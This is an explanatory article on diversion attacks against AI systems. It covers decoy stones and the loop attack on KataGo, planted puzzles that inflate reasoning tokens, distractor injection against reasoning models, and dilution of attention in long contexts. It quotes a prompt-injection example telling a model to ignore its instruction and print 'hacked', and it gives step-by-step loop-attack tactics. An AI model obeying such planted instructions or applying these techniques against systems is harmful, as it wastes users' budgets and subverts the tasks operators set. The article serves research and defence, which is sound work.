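# Diversion attacks on AI systems: decoy moves, distractor text and irrelevant context

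## What a diversion attack is and how AI systems divide their processing

A diversion attack succeeds because an AI system spends its processing on irrelevant material instead of the real threat or task. Researchers have reported such attacks, or failures that look like them, in programs that play board games, language models that read text from untrusted sources, and language models that work over very long inputs. It is an open question whether the same thing goes wrong in all three.

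The board game is usually Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues took a position from a recorded game in which Black's best move, at E1, kills a group of white stones. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, chose that move. After the researchers added two stones that didn't affect who was winning, KataGo instead played at E11, a mistake that amateur players can see. The move saved four black stones but gave up far more territory than it kept.

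In the second setting, a chatbot fetches a web page to answer a user's question, and someone has planted a planning puzzle in the page. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on this kind of material. The models worked on the puzzle in reasoning hidden from the user, then answered the question correctly. On three sets of questions, this reasoning grew by up to 13, 46 and 12 times, which made the answers slower and more expensive.

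The third setting does not require an attacker. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, gave language models a question and up to 128,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), only one passage of which contained the answer. They replaced some of the surrounding filler with Wikipedia passages on the same subject that did not contain the answer. For one model, 58% of the total loss in accuracy from these passages had occurred by the time they made up a tenth of the surrounding text.

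The victim is the system under attack. A decoy is an irrelevant move, text or task that an attacker supplies to draw processing. Distractor is a broader term for any irrelevant material in an input, whether or not anyone put it there to do harm, so the Wikipedia passages are distractors but not decoys. They are hard distractors because they resemble the relevant material closely enough for a system to confuse the two. The same experiment also used an easy distractor, a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky. The Go example does not quite fit these terms, because the experimenters placed both extra stones themselves, one for each side, rather than having an opponent steer KataGo into the position.

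### What each system has to divide

A modern Go program combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The policy part of the network selects the next move, and the value part predicts the winner (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Early versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each job. KataGo uses a single network for both (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The policy prior is the probability that the network gives a move before any search.

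The search then builds a tree of positions. From the current board, it follows a line of moves, favoring those that have a high prior, have scored well so far or have seldom been tried. When the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network scores it. The program uses that score to update the estimate for every move along the line, adds one visit to each, and starts again from the current board. When the search budget runs out, the program derives its choice from the visit counts, according to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of this family of methods. Budgets vary widely. Lan and colleagues gave KataGo at most 50 rounds of search in their main tests, while Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits and ran some games at 65,536.

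Visits are limited, so one spent on E11 is not available for E1. The prior decides where the first visits go. In the example above, 50 rounds of search failed to reveal that E1 was good because, according to Lan and colleagues, its prior had become too small. A decoy can therefore divert the system through the prior, before the search has made many visits.

Language models divide attention among tokens. Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that process each token by drawing on the tokens before it. A transformer contains many units called attention heads, and each head gives every available token an attention weight, which is a share of a fixed total. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. Different heads pick up different information, and Gao and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute finding relevant passages to roughly 1–2% of them.

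Because the total attention weight is fixed, one passage can gain weight only if others lose it. A passage with little weight has less influence on the output, but the network still does much the same computation on its tokens, unlike a move that gets few visits in a search. A few added tokens that match the question well can take a lot of weight from other passages, while a thousand that match it badly may take almost none.

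Many current models also write reasoning tokens, which are text that the model produces for itself before it answers. Models usually write more of them for harder problems, although what is hard for a model may not be hard for a person. Kumar and colleagues found that three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a sudoku and 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. These tokens take computation to produce, and services charge for them and limit how many a model may write. The context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once, also limits them. A user who reaches either limit may pay for an incomplete or empty answer.

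### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in the data so that the model follows them. In an example from *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), the model's task is to judge the attitude of a sentence, but the attacker has replaced the sentence with an order to ignore the previous instruction and print "hacked". An injection is direct if the attacker writes it into the prompt, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a web page, email or code file that the model later fetches. The planted puzzles in *OverThink* are indirect injections.

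Prompt injection is a way to get into a system, and diversion is a way the system can fail, so either can occur without the other. A model that follows an injected instruction to print "hacked" wastes hardly any processing, while one that solves a planted puzzle before answering the user wastes a lot without disobeying anyone. The difficult cases have elements of both. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted mathematics, coding and logic problems in prompts to make models fail their assigned task. In one set-up, a model had to judge which of two answers was better, and one answer contained an unrelated mathematics problem with a note telling the model to award a higher score if it solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues call this reasoning distraction and treat it as a distinct subclass of prompt injection.

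Some of their results do not clearly separate diversion from obedience. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% on a test of general knowledge, but less than 1% when the prompt contained a planted arithmetic problem. It also scored less than 1% under ordinary command-style injections, where it wrote fewer tokens on average than it did with no attack (542 against 941). For that model on that test, obedience explains the drop at least as well as diversion does.

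### Four candidate mechanisms

Suppose that a victim does overlook what matters. There are at least four ways in which that could come about.

Dilution means that relevant material loses influence because it shares the same processing with a lot of other material. A clause in a contract might count for less because ten thousand other sentences each take a small share of the attention. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, distinguish this cumulative effect from the case in which a single distractor outweighs the relevant material by itself.

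The other case is capture, in which one decoy takes the processing that the relevant material needed, as E11 appears to have done on the Go board. There is no sharp line between the two cases. In an illustration by Gao and colleagues with a hundred distractor passages, turning ten of them into hard distractors cuts the attention on the right passage by 76%. This resembles capture because only a few passages cause the drop, but no single passage causes it alone.

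Exhaustion occurs when the decoy uses up time, tokens or search before the system has done the real task. A coding assistant might work on a planted puzzle until it hits its token limit, leaving the bug unfixed. The main results of *OverThink* don't go this far, because the system still gives the correct answer, but the attack uses up somebody's budget.

Misjudgement differs from the other failures because the system examines the threat but evaluates it wrongly, so more processing may not help. The standard example is the loop attack on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. From the outside, this looks just like diversion, since a very strong program fails to respond to a danger that a novice would notice. But if KataGo did examine the danger,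 it lost because it misjudged the position, not because a decoy diverted it.

### Four tests

Four tests help to tell these mechanisms apart, and to tell diversion from failures that have nothing to do with it. The experiments, attacks and incidents described in later sections stand or fall by them. Each mechanism predicts a different pattern of results:

| Mechanism | Take the decoy away, keep the threat | Allow more processing | Use neutral filler of equal length | Measure where processing goes |
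|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Victim recovers | Little help if the total is fixed | Does similar harm | It spreads thinly |
| Capture | Victim recovers | Often helps a search | Does little harm | It gathers on the decoy |
| Exhaustion | Victim recovers | Helps, unless the decoy absorbs that too | Does little harm | The decoy uses it up first |
| Misjudgement | Error usually remains | Little help | Makes little difference | It reaches the threat, and the score is wrong |

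One test for a diversion attack is whether the system recovers when the decoy is removed and the threat stays. Lan et al. and Zhang et al. both count an attack as successful only if the victim is right without the added material and wrong with it. This excludes cases in which the victim would have failed anyway. It doesn't show how the added material causes the failure, because a model that follows a planted instruction will also recover when the instruction is removed.

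**Does the system recover when it gets more processing?** Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo's choice of move in 19 recorded games. One added stone was enough in 15 of them with 25 rounds of search, but in only 4 with 50. That is consistent with capture, though two added stones still worked in 13 games with 50 rounds. Recovery is fairly weak evidence by itself, and less informative than a failure to recover, because extra search repairs many kinds of mistakes. Tseng and colleagues found that their attacks on KataGo won less often as its visits rose but did not stop winning. They conclude that the network fails to represent ring-shaped groups that amateurs easily learn to recognise.

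The test is harder to run on a language model because extra reasoning tokens may go to the decoy, and no setting increases an attention head's total weight, which is fixed at 1.

Text that resembles the target can do more harm than unrelated filler of the same length. Ghaffari and colleagues had three models look up one record among 300, in about 20,000 tokens of text. With unrelated filler around the record, all three answered every question correctly. When the other records had the same format but concerned different entities, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 88.9%, the only statistically significant drop in the study. Length was constant, so the resemblance between records caused this modest drop.

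In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that when models had to solve a problem and not just look up a fact, accuracy fell even with only blank space between the facts and the question. Dilution could explain that drop, so they then masked the filler so that the model could give it no attention. Llama-3 8B, a small open model, still dropped from 97% to 47% on simple sums at 30,000 masked tokens, though the only change was the distance between the facts and the question. Larger models held up better, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost no accuracy on the same sums with blank space. Still, a long input can do harm without diverting attention, so only the harm beyond what filler of the same length causes is evidence of diversion.

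Go has a rough equivalent, in that most pointless stones are harmless. When Lan and colleagues searched for damaging ones, they could discard more than 99% of the altered positions after a quick check of the network's output.

The way to measure whether processing moved to a decoy depends on the system. A Go program's visit counts record how much of its search went to each move. Reasoning tokens are easy to count and, where the provider shows them, to read. Measuring attention weights requires access to the model's internals. With that access, Hung and colleagues found that under prompt injection certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the planted one, and that the shift is larger in attacks that succeed more often. They built a detector based on this shift, and *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) has since applied it in a realistic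 setting where the model acts as an agent.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model erred because its attention was diverted. In another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues, every wrong answer from GPT-4o repeated a decoy value from the text. Despite this strong behavioural evidence, they decline to conclude that interference in attention was the cause. Measuring a shift in attention still leaves some doubt about cause and effect, since attention may move to a planted instruction because the model has already taken that instruction as its task.

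## What theory predicts about divided processing

Search algorithms divide visits and transformers divide attention weight by exact rules, so we can calculate when a decoy should work and how much it should harm the victim's performance.

### How a search shares out visits

KataGo and similar programs choose which move to try next with a rule called PUCT. Wu gives KataGo's version:

score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

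V is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the move's policy prior, n is the number of times the move has been visited, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The program tries the move with the highest score. The second part of the score shrinks as the program visits the move and grows as it visits other moves, so a neglected move's score rises over time, at a rate that depends on its prior.

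Suppose there are only two moves, a decoy with a prior of 0.999 and a vital move, which answers the real threat, with a prior of 0.001. Suppose also that V is the same for both and c is 1. While every visit goes to the decoy, the second part of its score is 0.999√N/(1 + N), and the vital move's is 0.001√N. The vital move scores higher once 1 + N exceeds 999, so it gets its first visit after 999 visits to the decoy. By the same arithmetic, a search of 50 visits never tries a move whose prior is below about 2%. This fits Lan and colleagues' explanation that KataGo failed to find E1 in one position because the move's prior was small.

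An untried move has no average value, so the program has to assume one, and that assumption strongly affects how soon it tries the move. If the vital move starts 0.05 below the decoy, the program first tries it after about 4,300 visits. KataGo assumes an even lower value for untried moves. With the constants that Wu published (c = 1.1 and a reduction of about 0.2), it first tries the vital move after about 35,000 visits, although a Go program can play at a superhuman level with a few dozen.

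*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes how AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which KataGo builds, gives every untried move a starting value of zero. Values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) points out that a fixed starting value can be too high in one position and too low in another. In the two-move example, a program that rates the decoy at −0.5 tries the vital move almost at once, but one that rates it at 0.5 doesn't try the vital move until after about 252,000 visits. A program with this convention should therefore be easiest to divert when it rates its position as winning, correctly or not.

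One visit to the vital move may not be enough to make the program play it. If that visit shows that the move is better by 0.3, the search gives it every visit for a while. But the decoy already leads by almost a thousand visits, so a program that plays its most-visited move would still choose the decoy if the budget ran out at 1,500 visits. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) lists this lag among the weaknesses of choosing by visit counts.

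If the network instead scores the position after the vital move 0.3 too low, the search doesn't return to that move until after about 364,000 visits. This misjudgement looks like capture because almost all the visits go to the decoy. Wu noticed something like this in informal tests, where a good move could stay undiscovered because its first evaluation was negative. KataGo's training therefore forces some extra visits to moves that the search has already tried.

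### The horizon effect and search traps

Chess programmers encountered a kind of diversion decades earlier, in which the program produced the decoys itself. Berliner named it the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Programs of that period looked ahead a fixed number of half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) and then scored the position, usually after checking for captures.

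In one of Berliner's examples, the program plays White and searches three half-moves ahead. A black pawn is about to advance and trap White's bishop. If the bishop retreats at once, the pawn's advance falls within the search and the program detects the loss. So it first pushes a pawn to attack Black's knight. Black takes the pawn and White retreats the bishop, which uses up the three half-moves and leaves the trapping move beyond the search. No capture wins the bishop at that point, so the program counts it as safe.

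White has lost a pawn and the threat is still there. On the next turn, the program may give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a large lead into a hopeless position.

Berliner called these moves "diversions". They work by exhaustion, since each one uses up some of the search depth the program needs to see the threat. One remedy of the time extended the preferred line by two half-moves. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out but still missed longer ones, and Berliner concluded that moving the horizon was not an adequate solution. Modern Go programs don't search to a fixed depth, so the effect does not carry over exactly. But their search visits are also limited, and a forcing exchange can push a bad outcome further down the tree.

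Searches that pick promising lines have a different weakness. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied UCT, which predates PUCT and uses no policy prior. They defined a level-k trap as a position, reached by a player's own bad move, from which the opponent can force a win in k moves. They found shallow traps in roughly 12% of the positions they examined from 47 half-moves into grandmaster chess games.

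On a board with a level-5 trap, UCT scored the losing move at −0.066, when the correct score was −1, and its top-ranked move at −0.056. The researchers then started the search inside the trap, so no visits could go to other moves, and let it examine ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search would need. For traps at level 5 or deeper, the score generally stayed above −0.15, though some runs found the win at level 7.

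The error remained after the alternatives were gone, so it counts as misjudgement by the tests set out earlier. Inside the search tree, though, it looks a lot like diversion, because nearly 70% of the search in the level-5 trap went deeper than the winning line, into continuations that didn't matter.

Part of the trouble is that UCT, like PUCT, values a move by averaging the results of all the lines it has tried below it. If one reply out of twenty wins for the opponent and the rest lead to an even game, one visit to each gives an average of −0.05. The search has found the winning reply, but the nineteen harmless ones keep the average close to even. Later visits favour the winning reply, so the average eventually falls. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) shows that averaging can make early poor choices take a great deal of search to undo.

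Ramanujan and colleagues thought sudden traps were unlikely in Go, where the score builds up across the whole board. The loop attack on KataGo suggests that Go has at least a few of them.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) proves how badly PUCT itself can perform, using a game in which the player can stop at any step and collect a reward. The reward for stopping falls a little with each step, but reaching the end gives the largest reward. The priors are equal, so only the value of the early rewards holds the search back.

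The number of visits needed to reach the end grows doubly exponentially with the length of the chain, so each added step roughly squares it. Trying every line would take only exponentially many visits. This version of the proof doesn't apply to a program that never revisits a finished line, and real games rarely have this structure. But the result gives reason to doubt that a search will always find the vital move if it runs a bit longer. In some artificial games, more search even makes the choice worse. This problem was first found in exhaustive search in the 1980s, and *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports it for UCT.

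### How attention weight thins out

An attention head gives each item in the input a score, s, for how well it matches what the current token calls for. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

weight of item i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … )

If one relevant item scores D higher than each of n distractors, its weight is

1 / (1 + n × e^(−D))

With D = 5, the relevant item has about 148 times the weight of each distractor. It gets 59.7% of the total weight among 100 distractors, but only 1.5% among 10,000. This drop is due entirely to dilution, because the number of distractors grows while the weight of each one relative to the relevant item stays the same.

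Suppose ten hard distractors, which score only 1 below the relevant item, are added to the earlier 100. The relevant item's weight falls from 59.7% to 18.7%. Ten more easy distractors would have lowered it only to 57.4%. Each hard distractor takes as much weight as 55 easy ones.

Gao and colleagues prove that the first few hard distractors do the most damage when the total length stays the same. Replacing ten of the original 100 easy distractors with hard ones cuts the relevant item's weight from 59.7% to 18.9%. Replacing the other ninety cuts it to 2.6%, so the first ten account for about 70% of the total loss. The accuracy they measured fell in a similar pattern, which gives the explanation some support, but many other processes would also produce a steep drop that levels off.

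To keep half of the weight, the relevant item needs a lead equal to the natural logarithm of the number of distractors, which is 4.6 for 100 distractors, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the input's length to guarantee the relevant item a fixed share of the weight.

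Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that an ordinary transformer cannot keep increasing one item's lead in attention score indefinitely. A model has a finite vocabulary, and each layer turns a bounded range of inputs into a bounded range of outputs, however long the text is. Attention scores therefore lie between a fixed minimum and maximum. If the gap between these is δ and the text contains n items, no item's weight can exceed e^δ/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

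How soon this matters depends on the gap δ. Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found average gaps of 5.7 and 5.8 across the attention heads. At 5.7, no token can receive more than about 0.3% of the weight in an input of 100,000 tokens. But the gap in the smaller model's sharpest head was 14.8, and the limit doesn't restrict the weight in that head until the input passes two and a half million tokens. Since a few heads seem to do most of the retrieval, the average may be the wrong figure to use. The theorem shows that attention must eventually spread out, but not whether this happens at the lengths people use.

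The researchers also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 70.1% on sets of 512 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

### Repairs for softmax, and the opposite fault

One fix is to divide all the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, which widens the gaps between them. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap D from 5 to 10 and raises the relevant item's weight among 10,000 distractors from 1.5% to 69%. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature to suit each input, but this raised accuracy only from 12.4% to 14.0% on their largest sets. They call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

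Another repair multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of items, so that the relevant item's lead grows as fast as it needs to. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tried this on a small model that picks the right document out of a collection in its input. On one test with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the model's success rate was 0.2%. Scaling the scores and limiting how many documents compete in some layers together raised it to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search system built on the same base model. Adding an extra item to absorb spare weight barely helped, which makes sense because it doesn't change the ratio between the weights of relevant and irrelevant documents.

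Other designs drop softmax. The function in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives exactly zero weight to items that score below a threshold, so weak distractors don't reduce the relevant item's weight, however many there are. Keeping only the k highest-scoring items also limits how widely attention spreads, although *DashAttention* (2026) shows that in some layered versions attention spreads again when they combine scores from several heads.

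All of these repairs assume that the relevant item scores highest. If a single decoy outscores it by 1, the relevant item gets 27% of the weight, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that to 12%. A threshold or a top-k rule would also keep the decoy. *SSA* (2025) describes this fault of softmax, the opposite of dilution, in which one item with a very large score takes nearly all the weight whether or not it is relevant. So the formula predicts that sharper attention protects against dilution but makes this kind of capture worse.

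### Search and attention compared

Both systems divide a fixed total according to relative scores, and the resemblance goes further than that. Grill and colleagues show that the share of visits a move receives under PUCT comes close to

share = λ × P / (α − V)

where α is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. A softmax built from the same ingredients would make the share proportional to P × exp(V/λ). In both cases, λ acts as a temperature, because a smaller λ concentrates the shares on the best option. In a search, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The search therefore relies less on its prior and more on what it has found as the visits build up, while an ordinary attention head has no such adjustment as its input grows.

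Frankston and Howard illustrate the effect with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One wins 60% of the time and the other 40%. The search never stops visiting the worse machine, but that machine's share of visits keeps falling. With equal priors and c = 1, the formula gives a share of about 11% after 100 visits and 1.2% after 10,000.

The main reason to expect diversion to work differently in tree search and attention is that only the search has a built-in way to return to what it ignored. A move's PUCT score rises while the search visits other moves, so the search can return to it, even if that takes hundreds of thousands of visits. A single attention step computes its weights once, so it can't raise a passage's weight because the passage was ignored.

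Dilution also depends on the number of options. A Go program's priors sum to a fixed total too, but a full-sized board has only 361 points. A move whose logit is 5 higher than each of the 360 others would still get 29% of the total after a softmax. Dilution of the prior should therefore be a small problem in Go compared with capture, whereas both can occur in a long document.

A whole language model is less rigid than one attention step because it has many layers, and a model that writes reasoning tokens runs through them again for each token. A later step could therefore pick up a passage that an earlier one missed. But according to Bansal and colleagues, a new token in a single attention layer can carry only as much of the relevant item's signal as the attention it gives that item. More reasoning with the same diluted attention doesn't recover the passage unless some token first attends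 to it strongly. If the model then copies out the relevant sentence, for example, later tokens can use the copy.

### What the formulas leave open

None of this shows that a real failure happened for these reasons. The two-move example assumes that both moves have the same value, and a small change to that assumption turned capture into misjudgement with almost the same visit counts. A better test is to force the search to examine the vital move. If the program then scores it correctly, the problem was too few visits to that move. Lan and colleagues did something close to this to check their altered Go positions. They had a stronger search evaluate the position after the known best move.

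For language models, the equivalent is to change the attention scores and see whether the answers improve. The results so far conflict. Gollapudi and colleagues' gain is good evidence that dilution was hurting their retriever, a 0.6-billion-parameter model handling far more than the 256 documents it saw at a time in training. But when Gao and colleagues lowered the attention temperature of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.9, which should have shifted attention toward the relevant passage, accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained at a temperature of 1. If so, the experiment neither confirms nor rules out dilution as the explanation.

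There is also no formula for how much weight a correct answer requires. Bansal and colleagues count retrieval as successful when the relevant item's weight passes a threshold they choose. A fall in weight from 59.7% to 18.7% could make the answer wrong or leave it unchanged, depending on how later layers use the remaining weight.

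## Experiments with decoy stones and the loop attack in Go

Two sets of experiments on KataGo bear on whether a decoy can divert a search in practice. Lan and colleagues looked for harmless-looking stones that make KataGo miss a winning move. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo in complete games. When a human later won using the same method, press reports attributed the win to distraction. The two failures seem to have different causes.

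### Stones that should make no difference

Lan and colleagues called a stone meaningless if adding it changes a player's chance of winning no more than passing would. Nobody knows the true chance of winning in most positions, so they used an estimate from an examiner, KataGo with 800 visits per move, and allowed a difference of up to 10 percentage points. They also added stones only in areas that one side already controlled, because a stone there usually wastes a turn and people can check this quickly.

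The one-stone attack adds a stone and has the other player pass, so the same side is still to move. The two-stone attack adds one stone of each colour. The researchers worked backwards from the end of a recorded game, trying such additions until the victim chose a losing move. A typical game had about 600,000 possible altered positions.

An altered position counted as a success only if the victim's move cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The examiner also had to rate the original move as still good after the stones were added, by evaluating the position that followed it. So in every successful case, a KataGo search rated the right move correctly when it started from the position after that move. This suggests that the victim gave the right move too few visits rather than misjudging it, though the examiner had a far larger search budget.

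In the example where KataGo plays E11 and misses E1, the added stones are at B19 and P1. Both are on the edge of the board, at least eight lines from either move.

The researchers first attacked four programs without search, so each one played its network's preferred move. Across 99 recorded games, one decoy stone made KataGo play a losing move in 70%, and one or two stones did so in 92%. The three weaker programs (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI) failed in 87–93% of games with one stone and 96–97% with up to two.

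They then gave KataGo more search, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table also covers a second attack, which succeeds if the added stones make KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

| Visits per move | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
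| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

A little search made KataGo easier to fool with one stone. The attack's success rate fell steeply only at 50 visits, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the search having more chances to find the right move.

With a single visit, the program does no search that could be diverted, yet adding one stone was enough to produce a badly wrong estimate in every game. The added stones can therefore make the network misjudge a position as well as hide a good move from the search.

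Three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu (an intermediate club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur), checked 100 random examples. After a short look, they confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and they agreed about the rest after a longer discussion. They could confirm every losing move that a program played without search, but only 70% of those played with search. A program that looks ahead tends to avoid plain blunders, so its remaining mistakes are subtler. The claim that an amateur could see the error is therefore weaker for programs that search, which are the only ones a decoy can affect by diverting search visits.

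### The last move as a cue

A Go network of this kind receives the recent moves along with the current board. Lan and colleagues found that their attack often succeeded because the network relied too much on the last move. In the E1 example, White's last real move was at E3, two points from E1, and the added stones pushed that move further back in the record. When the network received E3 as the last move, it chose E1 even without search.

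The decoy stones seem to have done harm by displacing a cue that pointed to the right part of the board. KataGo then spent visits on another move and gave E1 too few. The stones did not draw the search to their own area, since E11 is far from them.

A forum discussion about chess programs, *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, suggests why training would produce this reliance. In self-play, a strong search picks the moves, so a plan just begun on the left is good evidence that the best next move is also there. A network that receives the recent moves will therefore probably learn to follow them.

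Something similar happens in chess. In *How Leela uses history planes*, Cooke (2018) gave the program Leela the same position with and without the moves that led to it. With the moves, Leela castled. Without them, it searched about 2,000 positions and then pushed a pawn, which let its opponent win its queen with a pin. This is one position from an eccentric opening, but the pieces were the same both times, so removing the move history was enough to change Leela's move.

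To reduce the network's reliance on the last move, Lan and colleagues ran it twice, once with the true record and once with the latest moves reordered, and averaged the two sets of move probabilities. Against KataGo's network without search, this cut the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%, and of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. In this test, this method protected the network better than 25 visits of search did. But both attacks still worked in most games, so the last move accounts for only part of the weakness.

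Wang and colleagues object that the added history is unrealistic because it implies that KataGo chose a seemingly poor move on its previous turn. The one-stone attack has the same problem, because the record shows KataGo either wasting a stone or passing in the middle of a fight. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

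This is a strong objection to treating the added stones as an attack that a real opponent could use, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. The objection also applies to the question of mechanism, though less strongly. If the network follows the last move because strong players' moves usually have a purpose, then a record that ends with two pointless moves removes a cue that was nearly always reliable in training.

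Within that limit, the decoy stones seem to make KataGo lose by drawing its search away from the right move. KataGo plays correctly until the stones appear, a larger search often restores the right move, and KataGo's evaluation scores that move well when the search is made to consider it. The evidence still lacks a count of the search visits each move received.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

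Wang and colleagues limited their attacker to legal moves in a normal game. They started with a small network with random weights and trained it by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When searching ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required the ability to query that network but not access to its weights.

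The researchers first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo without search. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later to the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

An earlier adversary, which took far less training, used a simpler trick, now known as the pass attack. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled, and got KataGo to pass. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and award KataGo the game. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) explains that the computer rules in these games gave an empty area to a player only if no enemy stones bordered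 it, so the scattered stones prevented most of KataGo's territory from counting.

The pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, after KataGo's final move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by about 86. Lan and colleagues objected that the adversary would lose if the board were scored realistically. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under the rules used in the games and that they had configured it to use them.

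KataGo was playing without search, so the scattered stones, though they look like decoys, could not have drawn visits away from other moves. The attack worked because the network misjudged the score. Searching with 32 visits per move corrected the misjudgement and stopped the attack, probably because a search can follow two passes to the end of the game, where the rules determine the true result. A rule against passing early also stopped the attack, and Wang and colleagues added that rule before training the adversary again.

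### How the loop attack works

The second adversary learned the loop attack. It depends on liberties, which are the empty points next to a group of stones. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Wang and colleagues describe the attack roughly as follows:

1. The attacker builds a small group in an area where the victim is strong and lets the victim surround it. The victim's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
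2. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside.
3. The attacker closes in until the ring can't escape, before the victim defends it.
4. Meanwhile, the attacker secures enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In one game that a strong player on the team analysed, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small group that was dead by normal standards. From move 74, it spent more than a hundred moves surrounding KataGo's ring with the help of those stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost.

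At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won most games when KataGo had ten million visits. Tseng and colleagues later trained new versions of the adversary that beat KataGo networks retrained to resist the attack. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the capture.

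The adversary is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project, shows a novice on the team beating it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Its games also tend to be decided by large margins. Of ten games at 4,096 visits in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won eight, most by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set up one capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

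Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the Go server KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

### Whether the human distracted the program

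Vice, following a report in the *Financial Times*, wrote that Pelrine made a large loop of stones around one of the program's groups while distracting it with moves in other corners. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* gave a similar account. If these accounts are right, the loop attack is a clear case of diversion by a human opponent.

The distraction account fits what a spectator would see, but a program that rated its ring as safe would play the same way without being distracted. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer with step-by-step instructions for the attack, warns that the program will "play away" instead of fighting for its life. It often does so with the small, slack moves that these programs play when they are far ahead.

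The attacker also needs its moves elsewhere because capturing the ring wins the game only if it holds enough of the remaining board. In the adversary's games, many of these moves were low and near the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps later, because KataGo ignores moves in areas where it is already strong. If so, these moves help the attack by making the threat seem unimportant rather than by giving KataGo something else to deal with.

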